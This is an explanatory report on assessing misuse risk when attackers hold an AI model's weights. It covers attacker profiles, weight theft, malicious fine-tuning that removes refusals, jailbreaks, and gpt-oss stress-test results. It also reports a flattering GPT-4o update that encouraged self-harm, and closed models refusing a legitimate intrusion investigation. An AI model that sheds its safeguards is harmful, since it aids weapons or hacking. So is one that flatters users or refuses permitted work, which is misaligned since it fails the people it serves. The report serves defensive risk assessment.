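# Assessing misuse risk when attackers can hold an AI model's weights and add tools to it

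## What an attacker gains by holding the weights

Assessors of misuse risk try to estimate how much deliberate harm people could do with an AI model, and whether the measures against that harm are good enough. They worry most about help with biological and chemical weapons and with attacks on computer systems. The best-known chatbots are offered as services. A company runs the model on its own machines, customers send in requests, and the company decides what to let through. But somebody outside the company who holds the model's weights can alter the model, connect other software to it and run it where nobody is watching. A test of the product as shipped then covers only one of the many systems an attacker might use.

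### Weights, and how outsiders come to hold them

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and fairly ordinary software that runs them. Training adjusts these numbers, often many billions of them, until the model gives useful replies to prompts. The weights hold the model's knowledge and any tendency to refuse dangerous requests that its developer trained into it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware of their own can run the model and change the weights.

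Most users never have access to a model's weights. They use the model through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request goes to the provider's computers, where the provider puts its own instructions in front of the request, may screen it, runs the model, may screen the answer, keeps a record and sends the text back. For misuse purposes, a chat application also counts as API access, because in both cases the user reaches the model only through the provider. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through its developer's own interface.

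Weights usually get out because the developer publishes them. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, and Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all released such models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access, from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and APIs, to releases that include the training data and code. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers keep the training code and data private. An attacker loses little by this, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

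Weights can also get out through theft or a leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak reassurance, because a competent thief would not announce the theft and the victim might not either. Bengio and colleagues also cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A stolen closed model would probably be more dangerous than a published one, because closed models are on average more capable and developers who never meant to publish the weights have had less reason to prepare them for misuse by attackers who hold them. Assessors can consider who could plausibly carry out such a theft when they choose which attackers to plan for.

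### Which controls survive release

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use. Some safeguards, such as trained refusals, are inside the weights. Others, such as filters, monitoring, identity checks and bans, are outside them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly divides defences for open-weight models into those built into the model, those in the software around it and those that consist of procedures.

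The safeguards around the weights depend on the provider running the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer loses on release, which includes nearly everything that frontier companies rely on for their closed models. Microsoft and NVIDIA reached the same conclusion from the customer's side in joint guidance of October 2026. They warn that provider-run safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, so an organisation that runs such a model may have to supply its own filters, rate limits and monitoring (reported in Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*). An attacker will not add these safeguards, though a law-abiding company may well do so.

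| Control | API access | Weight access |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions to the model | The provider writes the top layer and customers add theirs beneath it | Whoever runs the model writes all of them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider can run them on every exchange | The holder can switch them off |
| Logging and monitoring | The provider can scan the traffic for misuse | Only the holder sees the traffic |
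| Usage limits | The provider can cap the number and rate of requests | Only hardware and money limit use |
| Identity checks and bans | The provider can vet customers, close accounts and report them | There is no account to close |
| Further training | None, or only through a service that the provider can screen | Any training, on any data |
| Choice of tools | Customers can connect their own, but each request to the model passes through the provider | Any tool, with no third party in the loop |
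| Patching | The provider changes the model for everyone at once | The holder decides whether to take an update |
| Recall | The provider can withdraw the model | Nobody can call back the copies |

The middle column lists what a provider can do, but an assessor has to check how much of it a given provider does.

An attacker who holds the weights can delete any filters the developer ships alongside them. Trained refusals stay in the model unless someone removes them, so they still stop some people. But Casper and colleagues argue that a holder can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training on enough data, and that developers can hope at most to make this burdensome. Gaps in the model's knowledge are harder to remove than refusals, because the attacker has to train the model on the hazardous material that the developer left out. UK AISI counts this kind of data curation among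 the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The other is an audit with full access to the model, which doesn't reduce risk by itself but measures it more accurately before the developer decides whether to release the model.

Licences and the rules of hosting sites also still have some effect when attackers can hold the weights. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, forbids models designed for breaking into systems or producing malicious code, and it has acted on this rule. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that in early October 2026 the site took down an altered version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other altered models from the same maker stayed up. Such removals put off casual users, as Bengio and colleagues note, but a motivated person can still find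 a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

That copying makes a release irreversible, and Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI cases to show this. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which removed the problem for everybody. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which is now downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. If someone had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could only have published a better one and asked people to switch.

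Because releasing weights is irreversible, an assessment also has to cover a longer period. An API provider can be somewhat wrong about a model, watch what happens and correct the error. Published weights stay the same while the tools, training methods and hardware available to attackers keep improving, so an assessment made at release has to hold up against methods developed later.

### What each assessment has to find out

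An API assessment measures how well a deployed system, including its safeguards, withstands misuse. A weight-access assessment estimates the most capable system an attacker could build from the model. Some notation helps show how much the two differ.

Let $h(m, a, p)$ stand for how well an attacker does at some harmful task with a version $m$ of the model, additions $a$ such as tools, and prompts $p$. Through an API the provider fixes the version, call it $m_0$, and its safeguards let through only some set $S$ of the combinations of additions and prompts. Someone with the weights can use any version in the set $V(b)$ of those that a budget $b$ will pay for, and no provider blocks anything. The two assessments are then after these quantities:

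$$R_{\text{API}} = \max_{(a,p)\in S} h(m_0, a, p) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{weights}} = \max_{m\in V(b),\; a,\; p} h(m, a, p)$$

The unaltered model $m_0$ belongs to $V(b)$, because leaving the model unchanged requires no resources. An attacker with the weights can therefore normally do anything they could do through the API, so $R_{\text{weights}}$ is normally at least as large as $R_{\text{API}}$. However, a very large model needs hardware that many attackers cannot afford, and a provider's service may include tools that they cannot copy. For these attackers, the API may be more useful, even with its filters.

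The set $S$ appears only in the first expression. A developer that finds its model alarmingly good at some dangerous task can still make the API safe enough by adding filters that shrink $S$, and much of the argument for releasing frontier models through APIs takes this form. These filters don't lower the second quantity. To do that, the developer has to make the model itself less capable of the task or make dangerous versions too expensive to stay in $V(b)$.

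Nobody can compute the second maximum. Testers try some versions, tools and prompts, and their best result is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get. How close that bound is depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Poor results after half-hearted elicitation are weak evidence of what the model can't do. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers must reason about a distribution of possible downstream variants rather than one deployed system, and should treat capability tests under hostile further training as a necessary step before release.

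Some experimental evidence supports testing altered versions. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports attacks that changed models' weights or their internal activations (the intermediate values a model computes on the way to an answer), and concludes that prompt-only tests can miss worst-case failures. The direction of the effect is consistent with the inequality above, but its size may not carry over to current systems, because all the models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

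Results from October 2026 show how little an assessor can learn from testing a model only as shipped. The British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make to more than 130 models and scored them out of 100 on how consistently they refused. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that open-weight and closed models scored about the same, but versions from which someone had removed the refusals failed every time. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, another 2024 model, scored 97 as shipped and around 3 after alteration. The benchmark records whether a model provides what the user asked for, but not whether the answer would work, so it measures refusal and not capability. An assessment of weight access needs to measure capability, using a version of the model that no longer refuses.

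The additions $a$ are called test-time augmentation, which means anything that raises what a model achieves in use without changing its weights, such as a web browser, a searchable collection of documents, repeated attempts at the same task, or a second model that checks the first. (In image classification, the term has an older, narrower meaning, which is averaging a classifier's predictions over altered copies of one picture.) Often the addition is a scaffold, or harness, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. With a scaffold, a model that would otherwise return text and stop can run a command, read the error message and try something else.

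API customers also build scaffolds, many of them for legitimate software, but they cannot run them unobserved. Thousands of automated attempts to break into a system leave thousands of requests in the provider's records, and the provider can act on the pattern. An attacker who runs the model on their own machines leaves no such record with any provider.

### Cases in between

Fine-tuning services for closed models fit neither column of the table. Several providers sell such services, in which a customer uploads examples and the provider trains a private version of the model on them. The customer thereby changes the weights without holding them. Several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite for the danger of tampering used these services. Fine-tuning access is closer to an ordinary API in that the provider can inspect the examples, test the resulting model and withdraw it, but closer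 to weight access in that the customer can change how the model behaves. An assessment of a closed model that comes with fine-tuning has to include versions other than $m_0$.

A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can filter, log and ban, but the model's original developer cannot make it do so. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, describes a commercial service that sells access to mainstream models alongside models without refusals, one of which the service commissioned itself. Its customers use an API, but with hardly any of the protection against misuse that API access usually brings. Even strict hosts would not help much against a determined attacker, who can download the same weights and run the model without a host.

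Attackers without access to the weights can also get past a model's refusals, by using jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of them, that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Bengio and colleagues find that developers have made their systems harder to trick but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. In September 2026 the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to explain how to make weapons by manipulating the model's instructions, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Kimi is an open-weight model, but Mindgard did not need to alter it. If prompts can do this, someone assessing a model served through an API cannot count on refusals either, and has to know what the model would do without them.

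The two kinds of access therefore differ only in degree, but the difference is large. A jailbreak has to get past the filters as well as the refusals, it may stop working when the provider changes something, and it leaves traces tied to an account. An altered set of weights works every time, for everyone who has a copy. According to the same CBS News article, Anthropic found people using its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. This is evidence that misuse gets through on APIs, but the provider did notice it, and the developer of an open-weight model has no comparable way to do so.

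### How many altered models there are

Removing refusals from open-weight models used to take some expertise but has become a hobby. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face had over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024 (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). "Abliterated" is the community's label for a model whose refusals someone has removed using one particular method.

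Later counts are mostly higher, but they measure different things, so they don't show a trend. 何 reports that the publication Transformer found more than 6,500 models in July under that label or either of two similar ones. CBS News counted over 8,000 results around the start of October when searching for the single word "abliterated". Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories in late September by including everything its uploader advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. A repository is one entry on the site, and several entries can hold the same model in different formats. Most of the difference between 6,500 and 29,000 probably comes from what people searched for, though the number of models likely also grew over the summer.

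The most careful count of altered models is 10a Labs', which covers January 2024 to March 2026. Its researchers gathered 17,727 candidate repositories, mostly through keyword searches, and had a language model sort them. About 30% were false positives, which is a reason to discount any count based on search terms alone. Of the remaining 12,360, only 3,471 were original altered models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies of these for use on ordinary hardware, and the rest were mixtures of models and harmful datasets. Each original had 2.4 copies on average, usually under someone else's account, which is why removing an original achieves so little, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. New originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after software that automates the alteration appeared in late 2025.

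How much people use these models is less clear. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the developer of one such program told the Financial Times people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. These are his own figures, and download counts don't show how many people used the models. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that build on altered models or recommend them. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorist or extremist use apart from one extremist chatbot.

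Models altered to remove refusals are also a small share of all modified models. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report of August 2026 that counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. 10a Labs' percentages imply that roughly 3,750 of the repositories it counted derive from Qwen, or about one in forty of that total, though the two counts cover different periods. Some people also have good reasons to want a model without refusals. Hugging Face's head of machine learning and society told CBS News that the company used open-weight models to investigate an intrusion into its servers by OpenAI agents. Closed models had misclassified the work as an attack and refused to help.

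How quickly altered models appear may matter more to an assessor than the totals. Tech Against Terrorism found that altered versions of popular open-weight models appear online less than three days after release. Over the summer, it found builds advertised as an altered version of one Alibaba model within a day. An attacker who wants a popular model without its refusals therefore rarely needs the skill to remove them, and can instead wait a few days for an altered version.

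## Deciding which attackers to plan for

The weight-access quantity $R_{\text{weights}}$ depends on the attacker's budget $b$. A hobbyist and an intelligence service can download the same file, but they will build very different systems from it. Before testing, assessors therefore have to choose which attackers to consider and write down each one's resources.

### What goes into an attacker profile

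Each thing the assessor assumes about an attacker fixes some setting in a later test.

| Assumption about the attacker | What it settles in the tests |
|---|---|
| Skill | Whether novices or specialists alter and prompt the model |
| Money and computing power | How much further training the testers do, and how large a model they can use |
| Data | What material they train on |
| Tools | Which software they connect to the model |
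| Patience | How many attempts they allow and how long each run lasts |
| Need to stay hidden | Whether a failed attempt costs the attacker anything |

The danger implied by a model's test score depends partly on whether the attacker needs to stay hidden, which is easy to overlook. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss before its release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated that the model would need several hundred attempts per task to do well on professional-level hacking exercises. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machine can tolerate that many failures, but someone attacking a live network probably can't, because each failure risks alerting the defenders.

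A profile also needs to cover what the attacker would use the model for. In its draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to identify the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how much the model's capabilities matter to each task, and the harm itself. It also asks them to consider how many such actors exist and how willing they are to cause harm. One capability can need several profiles, since a criminal group and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways. Some attackers who once seemed speculative now get serious attention. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), developers and government AI institutes treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern.

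Testers rarely have all the resources of the attacker in the profile. They may have less time or less specialist knowledge, and some realistic simulations would be illegal or dangerous. To compensate, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends making the testers' job easier, for instance by giving them more access to the model or splitting a hard task into pieces, and allowing for any remaining gap when interpreting the results. Testers need a written profile to judge how large that gap is.

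### The attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues published an unusually explicit attacker profile. Their attacker has technical expertise in machine learning, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs), the ability to collect data on harmful subjects, and a computing budget of roughly seven figures in US dollars. The attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so they have to start from the published weights, though they can train them much further.

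This standard is more demanding than testing only the released model. The researchers also used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few outsiders could match. But their training data were fairly small and had gaps, and the software they added was basic, so a patient attacker with better tools might get further. The simulated attacker is probably better than most real ones at training the model, but worse than some at building software around it.

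The profile also combines an expert who trains the model with a novice who uses it. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology if it would give novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. But a novice could not have carried out OpenAI's further training, and Wallace and colleagues note that even assembling some of the datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has. They treat the result as an upper bound on what a novice could gain. A novice would come close to that bound only if an expert did the training and handed over the model.

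METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. One of its most urgent recommendations was that OpenAI state its assumptions about low-resource attackers' computing power, expertise and access to data, and METR considered the published profile to meet this request. METR also noted that nobody had asked it to consider actors with more resources than the profile allows. Its example was a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and releases the new weights for others to build on. The start-up might intend no harm, but the same training can improve both legitimate and dangerous biology. Wallace and colleagues recognise that harmless training can produce harmful capability as a by-product, but they tested this only up to their attacker's budget.

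Another weak point is the assumption that the attacker cannot build a comparable model from scratch, because it gets less secure with time. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, cite evidence that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, the computation needed to match a fixed model after $t$ months would be

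$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{-t/8}$$

where $C_0$ is the amount needed at release. After two years it would be an eighth of the original. The historical rate may not hold, and attackers benefit only from methods they know about. Even so, a profile that was reasonable on release day can become too weak while the weights are still in circulation. When attackers can build an equivalent model themselves, the old weights matter less, but their budgets for improving newer published models will also go further.

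### Four tiers, and how altered models pass between them

Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise working on AI safety, and the model developer Z.AI cover a wider range of attackers. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has four tiers:

- **Ordinary users** don't change the weights. They rely on existing software for running models, published jailbreaks and other ready-made ways around safeguards.
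- **Skilled developers** have one machine's worth of serious computing power and use publicly available tools to train or edit models.
- **Professional teams** have the engineers to retrain a model fully and to build and tune a complete system around it.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

OpenAI's assumed attacker falls between the last two tiers, with strong expertise and plenty of money, but less than a leading developer has. METR's start-up might fall in either tier, depending on its funding.

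Concordia AI and Z.AI consider the interaction between attacker tiers more important than any single tier, because a capable team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, after which ordinary users only have to download the result. Testing each tier separately, with ordinary users given the released model and professional teams a heavily retrained one, would therefore underestimate what the lower tiers can do.

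Some notation makes the dependence explicit. Let $b_i$ be what tier $i$ can spend on altering a model and $k_i$ what it can spend on running one. Let $P$ be the set of altered versions that anyone has published, and $c(m)$ the cost of running version $m$. The versions available to tier $i$ are then

$$A_i = \{\, m \in V(b_i) \cup P \;:\; c(m) \le k_i \,\}$$

Testing the tiers separately assumes that $P$ is empty. But each published version adds to $P$, and so to $A_i$ for every tier that can run it, whoever made it. The cost of altering a model therefore limits ordinary users only until someone else alters it and shares the result.

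A specialist will get more out of the same version of a model than a less skilled attacker, because the specialist will ask better questions, notice wrong answers and connect better tools. An assessor should therefore treat altering a model and using it as separate roles, and test heavily altered models with people who have little skill as well as with experts.

How much this raises the risk depends on who publishes. An intelligence service that has trained a model for its own operations has good reason to keep it private, and so does a criminal group with a profitable tool. Hobbyists and companies have reasons to publish, such as reputation, customers or a belief in open research. The most capable actor willing to share therefore sets the limit for the lower tiers, and that actor may be much less capable than the best-resourced attacker.

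The altered models on Hugging Face show that people readily share versions without refusals. They are much weaker evidence about versions with added dangerous capability, which take more work to make and which fewer people have an innocent reason to create. Assessors have to use their judgement about how likely those more dangerous versions are to reach ordinary users.

### When the attacker has stolen the weights

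This also applies to companies that never publish their weights, because someone could steal them. Such a company has to assess who could carry out the theft and what they could do with the weights afterwards.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, identified 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including hacking, bribery and physical break-ins. It also sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the definitions of these classes unchanged in July 2026 and built on them.

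| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional security knowledge | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
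| OC4 | 100 people with varied professional experience, backed by a state | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, backed by a state | Years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes. For example, a system at SL3 can probably stop OC3 operations, but offers no such assurance against OC4. The definition of SL5 is weaker, describing a system that could only "plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for reaching that level in AI data centres.

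Defenses that would probably stop a single operation may still fail when there are many attempts. If one operation succeeds with probability $q$, then at least one of $n$ independent operations succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. With an invented value of 2% for $q$, fifty operations against developers of similar models would give a 64% chance of at least one theft. Real operations are not independent and nobody knows $q$, but RAND makes the same general point about its own feasibility scores, which concern single operations. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, also expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more capable, so a budget that once bought an OC2 operation may come to buy something closer to OC3.

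A thief who has the weights can use them cheaply. According to RAND, the thief needs only two other things, the computing power to run the model and its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. RAND quotes a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimates that running a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. At half a cent, $1,000 pays for 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. These are estimates from 2024, and a thief running a model at small scale would pay more per word than a company with thousands of customers, but would still pay far less than the cost of training the model.

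RAND's researchers did not cover how to plan for the harm that follows a theft, so a misuse assessment has to. A closed developer whose security reaches SL3 should assume that the most likely outside thief is a state. A state can retrain the model extensively and connect it to private data and tools, so the developer has to test the same altered, unfiltered versions it would test for an open-weight release. Some of the harm may be smaller than it looks, because a state able to steal the weights may already have experts who could supply the same knowledge.

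However, a thief doesn't need a state's budget or any plan to use the model. An insider, who counts as OC3 because of their access, might post the weights online, where attackers in all four of the framework's tiers could get them. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. A developer that plans only for spies would overlook this kind of leak. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to consider insiders when they estimate the misuse risk from unauthorised access. It also advises them to wait until the risk of theft is low enough before developing a model whose safety relies on secrecy.

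### What it costs to run an open-weight model

The cost of running a model, $c(m)$ in the notation above, comes mostly from memory. A computer has to hold the weights in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. $N$ weights stored at $s$ bits each take up $Ns/8$ bytes. Developers often store weights at 16 bits, and compressed copies commonly use 4, usually with some loss of quality.

This example uses a small model with 8 billion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and a very large one with 1 trillion. The large one needs accelerators, the specialised processors used in AI data centres. We assume that each accelerator has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory and rents for $3 an hour, a round figure because rates differ between suppliers and change often.

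| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware that holds it | Rent for a week of continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights at 4 bits | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop | None |
| 8 billion weights at 16 bits | 16 GB | A good gaming computer, or one accelerator | $504 for the accelerator |
| 1 trillion weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 8 accelerators in one machine | $4,032 |
| 1 trillion weights at 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 32 accelerators in four machines | $16,128 |

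The hardware in the table leaves some memory for the text the model is processing. Long documents or many simultaneous runs would need more memory.

Every tier can afford the small model. The compressed large model fits on a single eight-accelerator machine, which is roughly what the framework allows a skilled developer. A week's rent exceeds RAND's OC1 budget but is well within the OC2 budget of $10,000, and would still fit if the assumed price doubled. An ordinary user who knew how to set up the machine could rent it for an evening at $24 an hour. The uncompressed large model suits a professional team better, because the engineering needed to spread one model over four machines is as much an obstacle as the rent.

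Retraining a model costs more than running it, because the usual methods keep several extra numbers in memory for each weight they change. Cheaper methods train a small addition and leave most of the weights unchanged. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, with a seven-figure budget, could afford a lot of either kind of retraining on a model of moderate size. At $3 an hour, $1 million buys about 333,000 accelerator-hours, enough to run 256 accelerators for 54 days.

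### Whether frontier-size models are out of reach

Some people argue that the largest open-weight models are too big for most attackers to use, so releasing them mainly increases the risk from well-resourced attackers. Concordia AI and Z.AI accept a version of this argument in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They observe that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and conclude that these models lower barriers mainly for malicious actors with resources. The argument has some merit, since few people own a machine with eight data-centre accelerators.

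But attackers can rent the hardware instead of buying it. On the figures above, a week's rental costs about as much as a decent second-hand motorbike. Renting does bring back a third party, the cloud company, which can check who its customers are and close accounts. It usually doesn't read what they ask a model running on the rented machine, though, so it is a much weaker control than an API provider. The US telecommunications agency NTIA has noted that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which matters for whether legal measures such as takedown requests can work. Attackers can also avoid the setup work by paying a hosting service that already offers models without refusals.

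Attackers who can't afford to run a large model can use a smaller derivative instead. People publish compressed copies of large models and train small models on the outputs of large ones (distillation). Both usually lose some capability. Testers can measure whether they lose enough to be harmless by running the dangerous-capability tests on the versions that each tier of attacker can afford, as well as on the full model. The answer will change over time. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach OpenAI's High threshold.

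The objection is stronger for altering models than for running them. Fully retraining a trillion-weight model still takes a professional team, so there will be fewer heavily retrained versions of such a model than of a small one, and they will probably take longer to appear. This gives defenders some time after a release, unless a team capable of the retraining publishes its version early.

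## Testing the model after its safeguards have been trained away

Once assessors have decided which kind of attacker to consider, they can try to build what that attacker would build and measure how dangerous it is. Few developers of open-weight models have done this. Most test the model they are about to publish and report how often it refuses harmful requests. Refusal rates are useful for assessing a chatbot but are a poor guide to what someone with the weights could do.

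### What refusal rates leave out

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It depends on how the developer trained the model to behave, and hardly at all on what the model knows. Two models can refuse to explain a dangerous procedure and get the same score, even if one has learned the procedure in detail and the other knows nothing about it. Removing the refusals makes only the knowledgeable model more dangerous.

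Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is in tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to stop refusing and gave it further training in biology, it scored above the human experts.

Refusal rates tend to overstate how often a model would refuse in real use, so they are flawed even as a measure of behaviour. The benchmark that CTC Sentinel described in July 2026 covered 27 models, including two builds without safeguards for comparison with their standard versions. The testers framed each request in three ways, from openly harmful to benign, but never followed up, tried a jailbreak or asked again after a refusal. According to the article, every figure is therefore a lower bound on compliance, because ordinary users start rephrasing within minutes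 of being refused.

### Removing refusals and adding capability

Wallace and colleagues introduced the term malicious fine-tuning for further training meant to make a model as harmful as possible. They distinguish two kinds. Anti-refusal training makes the model comply with requests it used to decline. Domain-specific training tries to make it better at a dangerous subject, such as biology or hacking.

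The notation from earlier sections helps to keep these apart. Let $m_0$ be the released model, $m_r$ a version without refusals, and $m_d$ a version that has also had domain-specific training. With the same tools and prompts throughout, an attacker's total gain from altering the model is

$$h(m_d) - h(m_0) = \underbrace{h(m_r) - h(m_0)}_{\text{hidden by refusals}} + \underbrace{h(m_d) - h(m_r)}_{\text{added by training}}$$

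Almost any attacker can get the capabilities that a model's refusals were hiding, because versions of popular models with the refusals removed appear online within days. Adding new capabilities through further training takes data, money and expertise, so it depends much more on the attacker's resources. If testers report only the combined result, readers can't tell which attackers could achieve it. METR asked OpenAI to separate the two before the gpt-oss release, and the published study includes results for a version with anti-refusal training alone.

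OpenAI easily removed its model's refusals by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Developers call such a model "helpful-only".

The rest of the study covers domain-specific training of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models OpenAI released. OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI systems that speed up AI research, but the researchers did no special training for it because they judged the model far from the threshold and thought a little more training would not change this.

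### The biology results

For biology, the researchers trained the model with a web browser, so that it learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading what it found. They combined public and internal biology questions with browsing exercises and the anti-refusal material. They also made laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes for the model to find, because in early experiments it trailed human experts most at finding such mistakes.

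They then ran four evaluations of their own. (Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen3 Thinking were the leading open-weight models they used for comparison, and o3 was an OpenAI closed model, which they tested in a helpful-only version.)

| Evaluation | Task | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80%, from the experts' most common answers | One point above o3, comparable to Kimi K2 |
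| ProtocolQA | Short answers identifying errors in laboratory protocols | 54%, the 80th-percentile expert | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Below o3, within noise of all three open models |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing faults in unpublished protocols | The 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | Below o3, clearly above all three open models |

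The model did well where a good written answer was enough, but it was worse than experts at debugging protocols, even though it had been trained for that. TroubleshootingBench is probably the hardest of the four tests to pass by searching, because experts wrote up procedures they had used themselves and could not find online.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. They covered the knowledge needed to work with particular pathogens, basic molecular biology, troubleshooting in virology, and questions that only a few specialists could answer. On average, the fine-tuned versions scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 percentage points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so the comparison leaves out both models.

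The lead probably also overstates how much better gpt-oss was as a starting point for an attacker. Wallace and colleagues maliciously fine-tuned their own model but not the rivals, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimate what the rivals could do in the worst case. This makes the comparison a cautious test of whether gpt-oss adds to existing dangers, but it does not show how dangerous the best fine-tuned open model already was.

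All eight are written tests, and most use harmless questions about steps that would delay someone trying to cause harm. They don't show whether a person could follow the model's advice in a laboratory.

### The cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a purpose-built program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The challenges came from high-school, university and unclassified sets. The researchers kept a professional-level set for the final test and used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training. The model had a command line with security software and a web browser, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions.

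The gpt-oss model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss on every test. The researchers also tried training the model on another model's successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

They then tested the models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks where the attacker has to chain several steps together. They rated four easy and one medium. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. The researchers didn't test humans but expected that a security professional could solve all five. Even these ranges are simpler than a real company's network, so in mid-2025 the models lacked something essential for carrying out attacks on their own. But because every model scored zero, the test can't show whether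 fine-tuning brought one of them closer to succeeding.

### Why browsing helped with biology but not with hacking

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, but neither could help much with hacking. The released model never refused any of the cybersecurity tasks, so refusals weren't hiding any of its hacking ability. The model also rarely used its browser, even after training with it. It didn't try to browse on 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

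Many of the biology questions depend on facts or experience that somebody has written down, and a model that searches well can find these. The hacking attempts mostly failed because the model lost time on slow commands, misused its tools, neglected hints and gave up on promising approaches too early, and searching the web can't fix these problems. gpt-oss had also already been trained extensively to carry out long tasks, so training it on a few hundred more puzzles added little.

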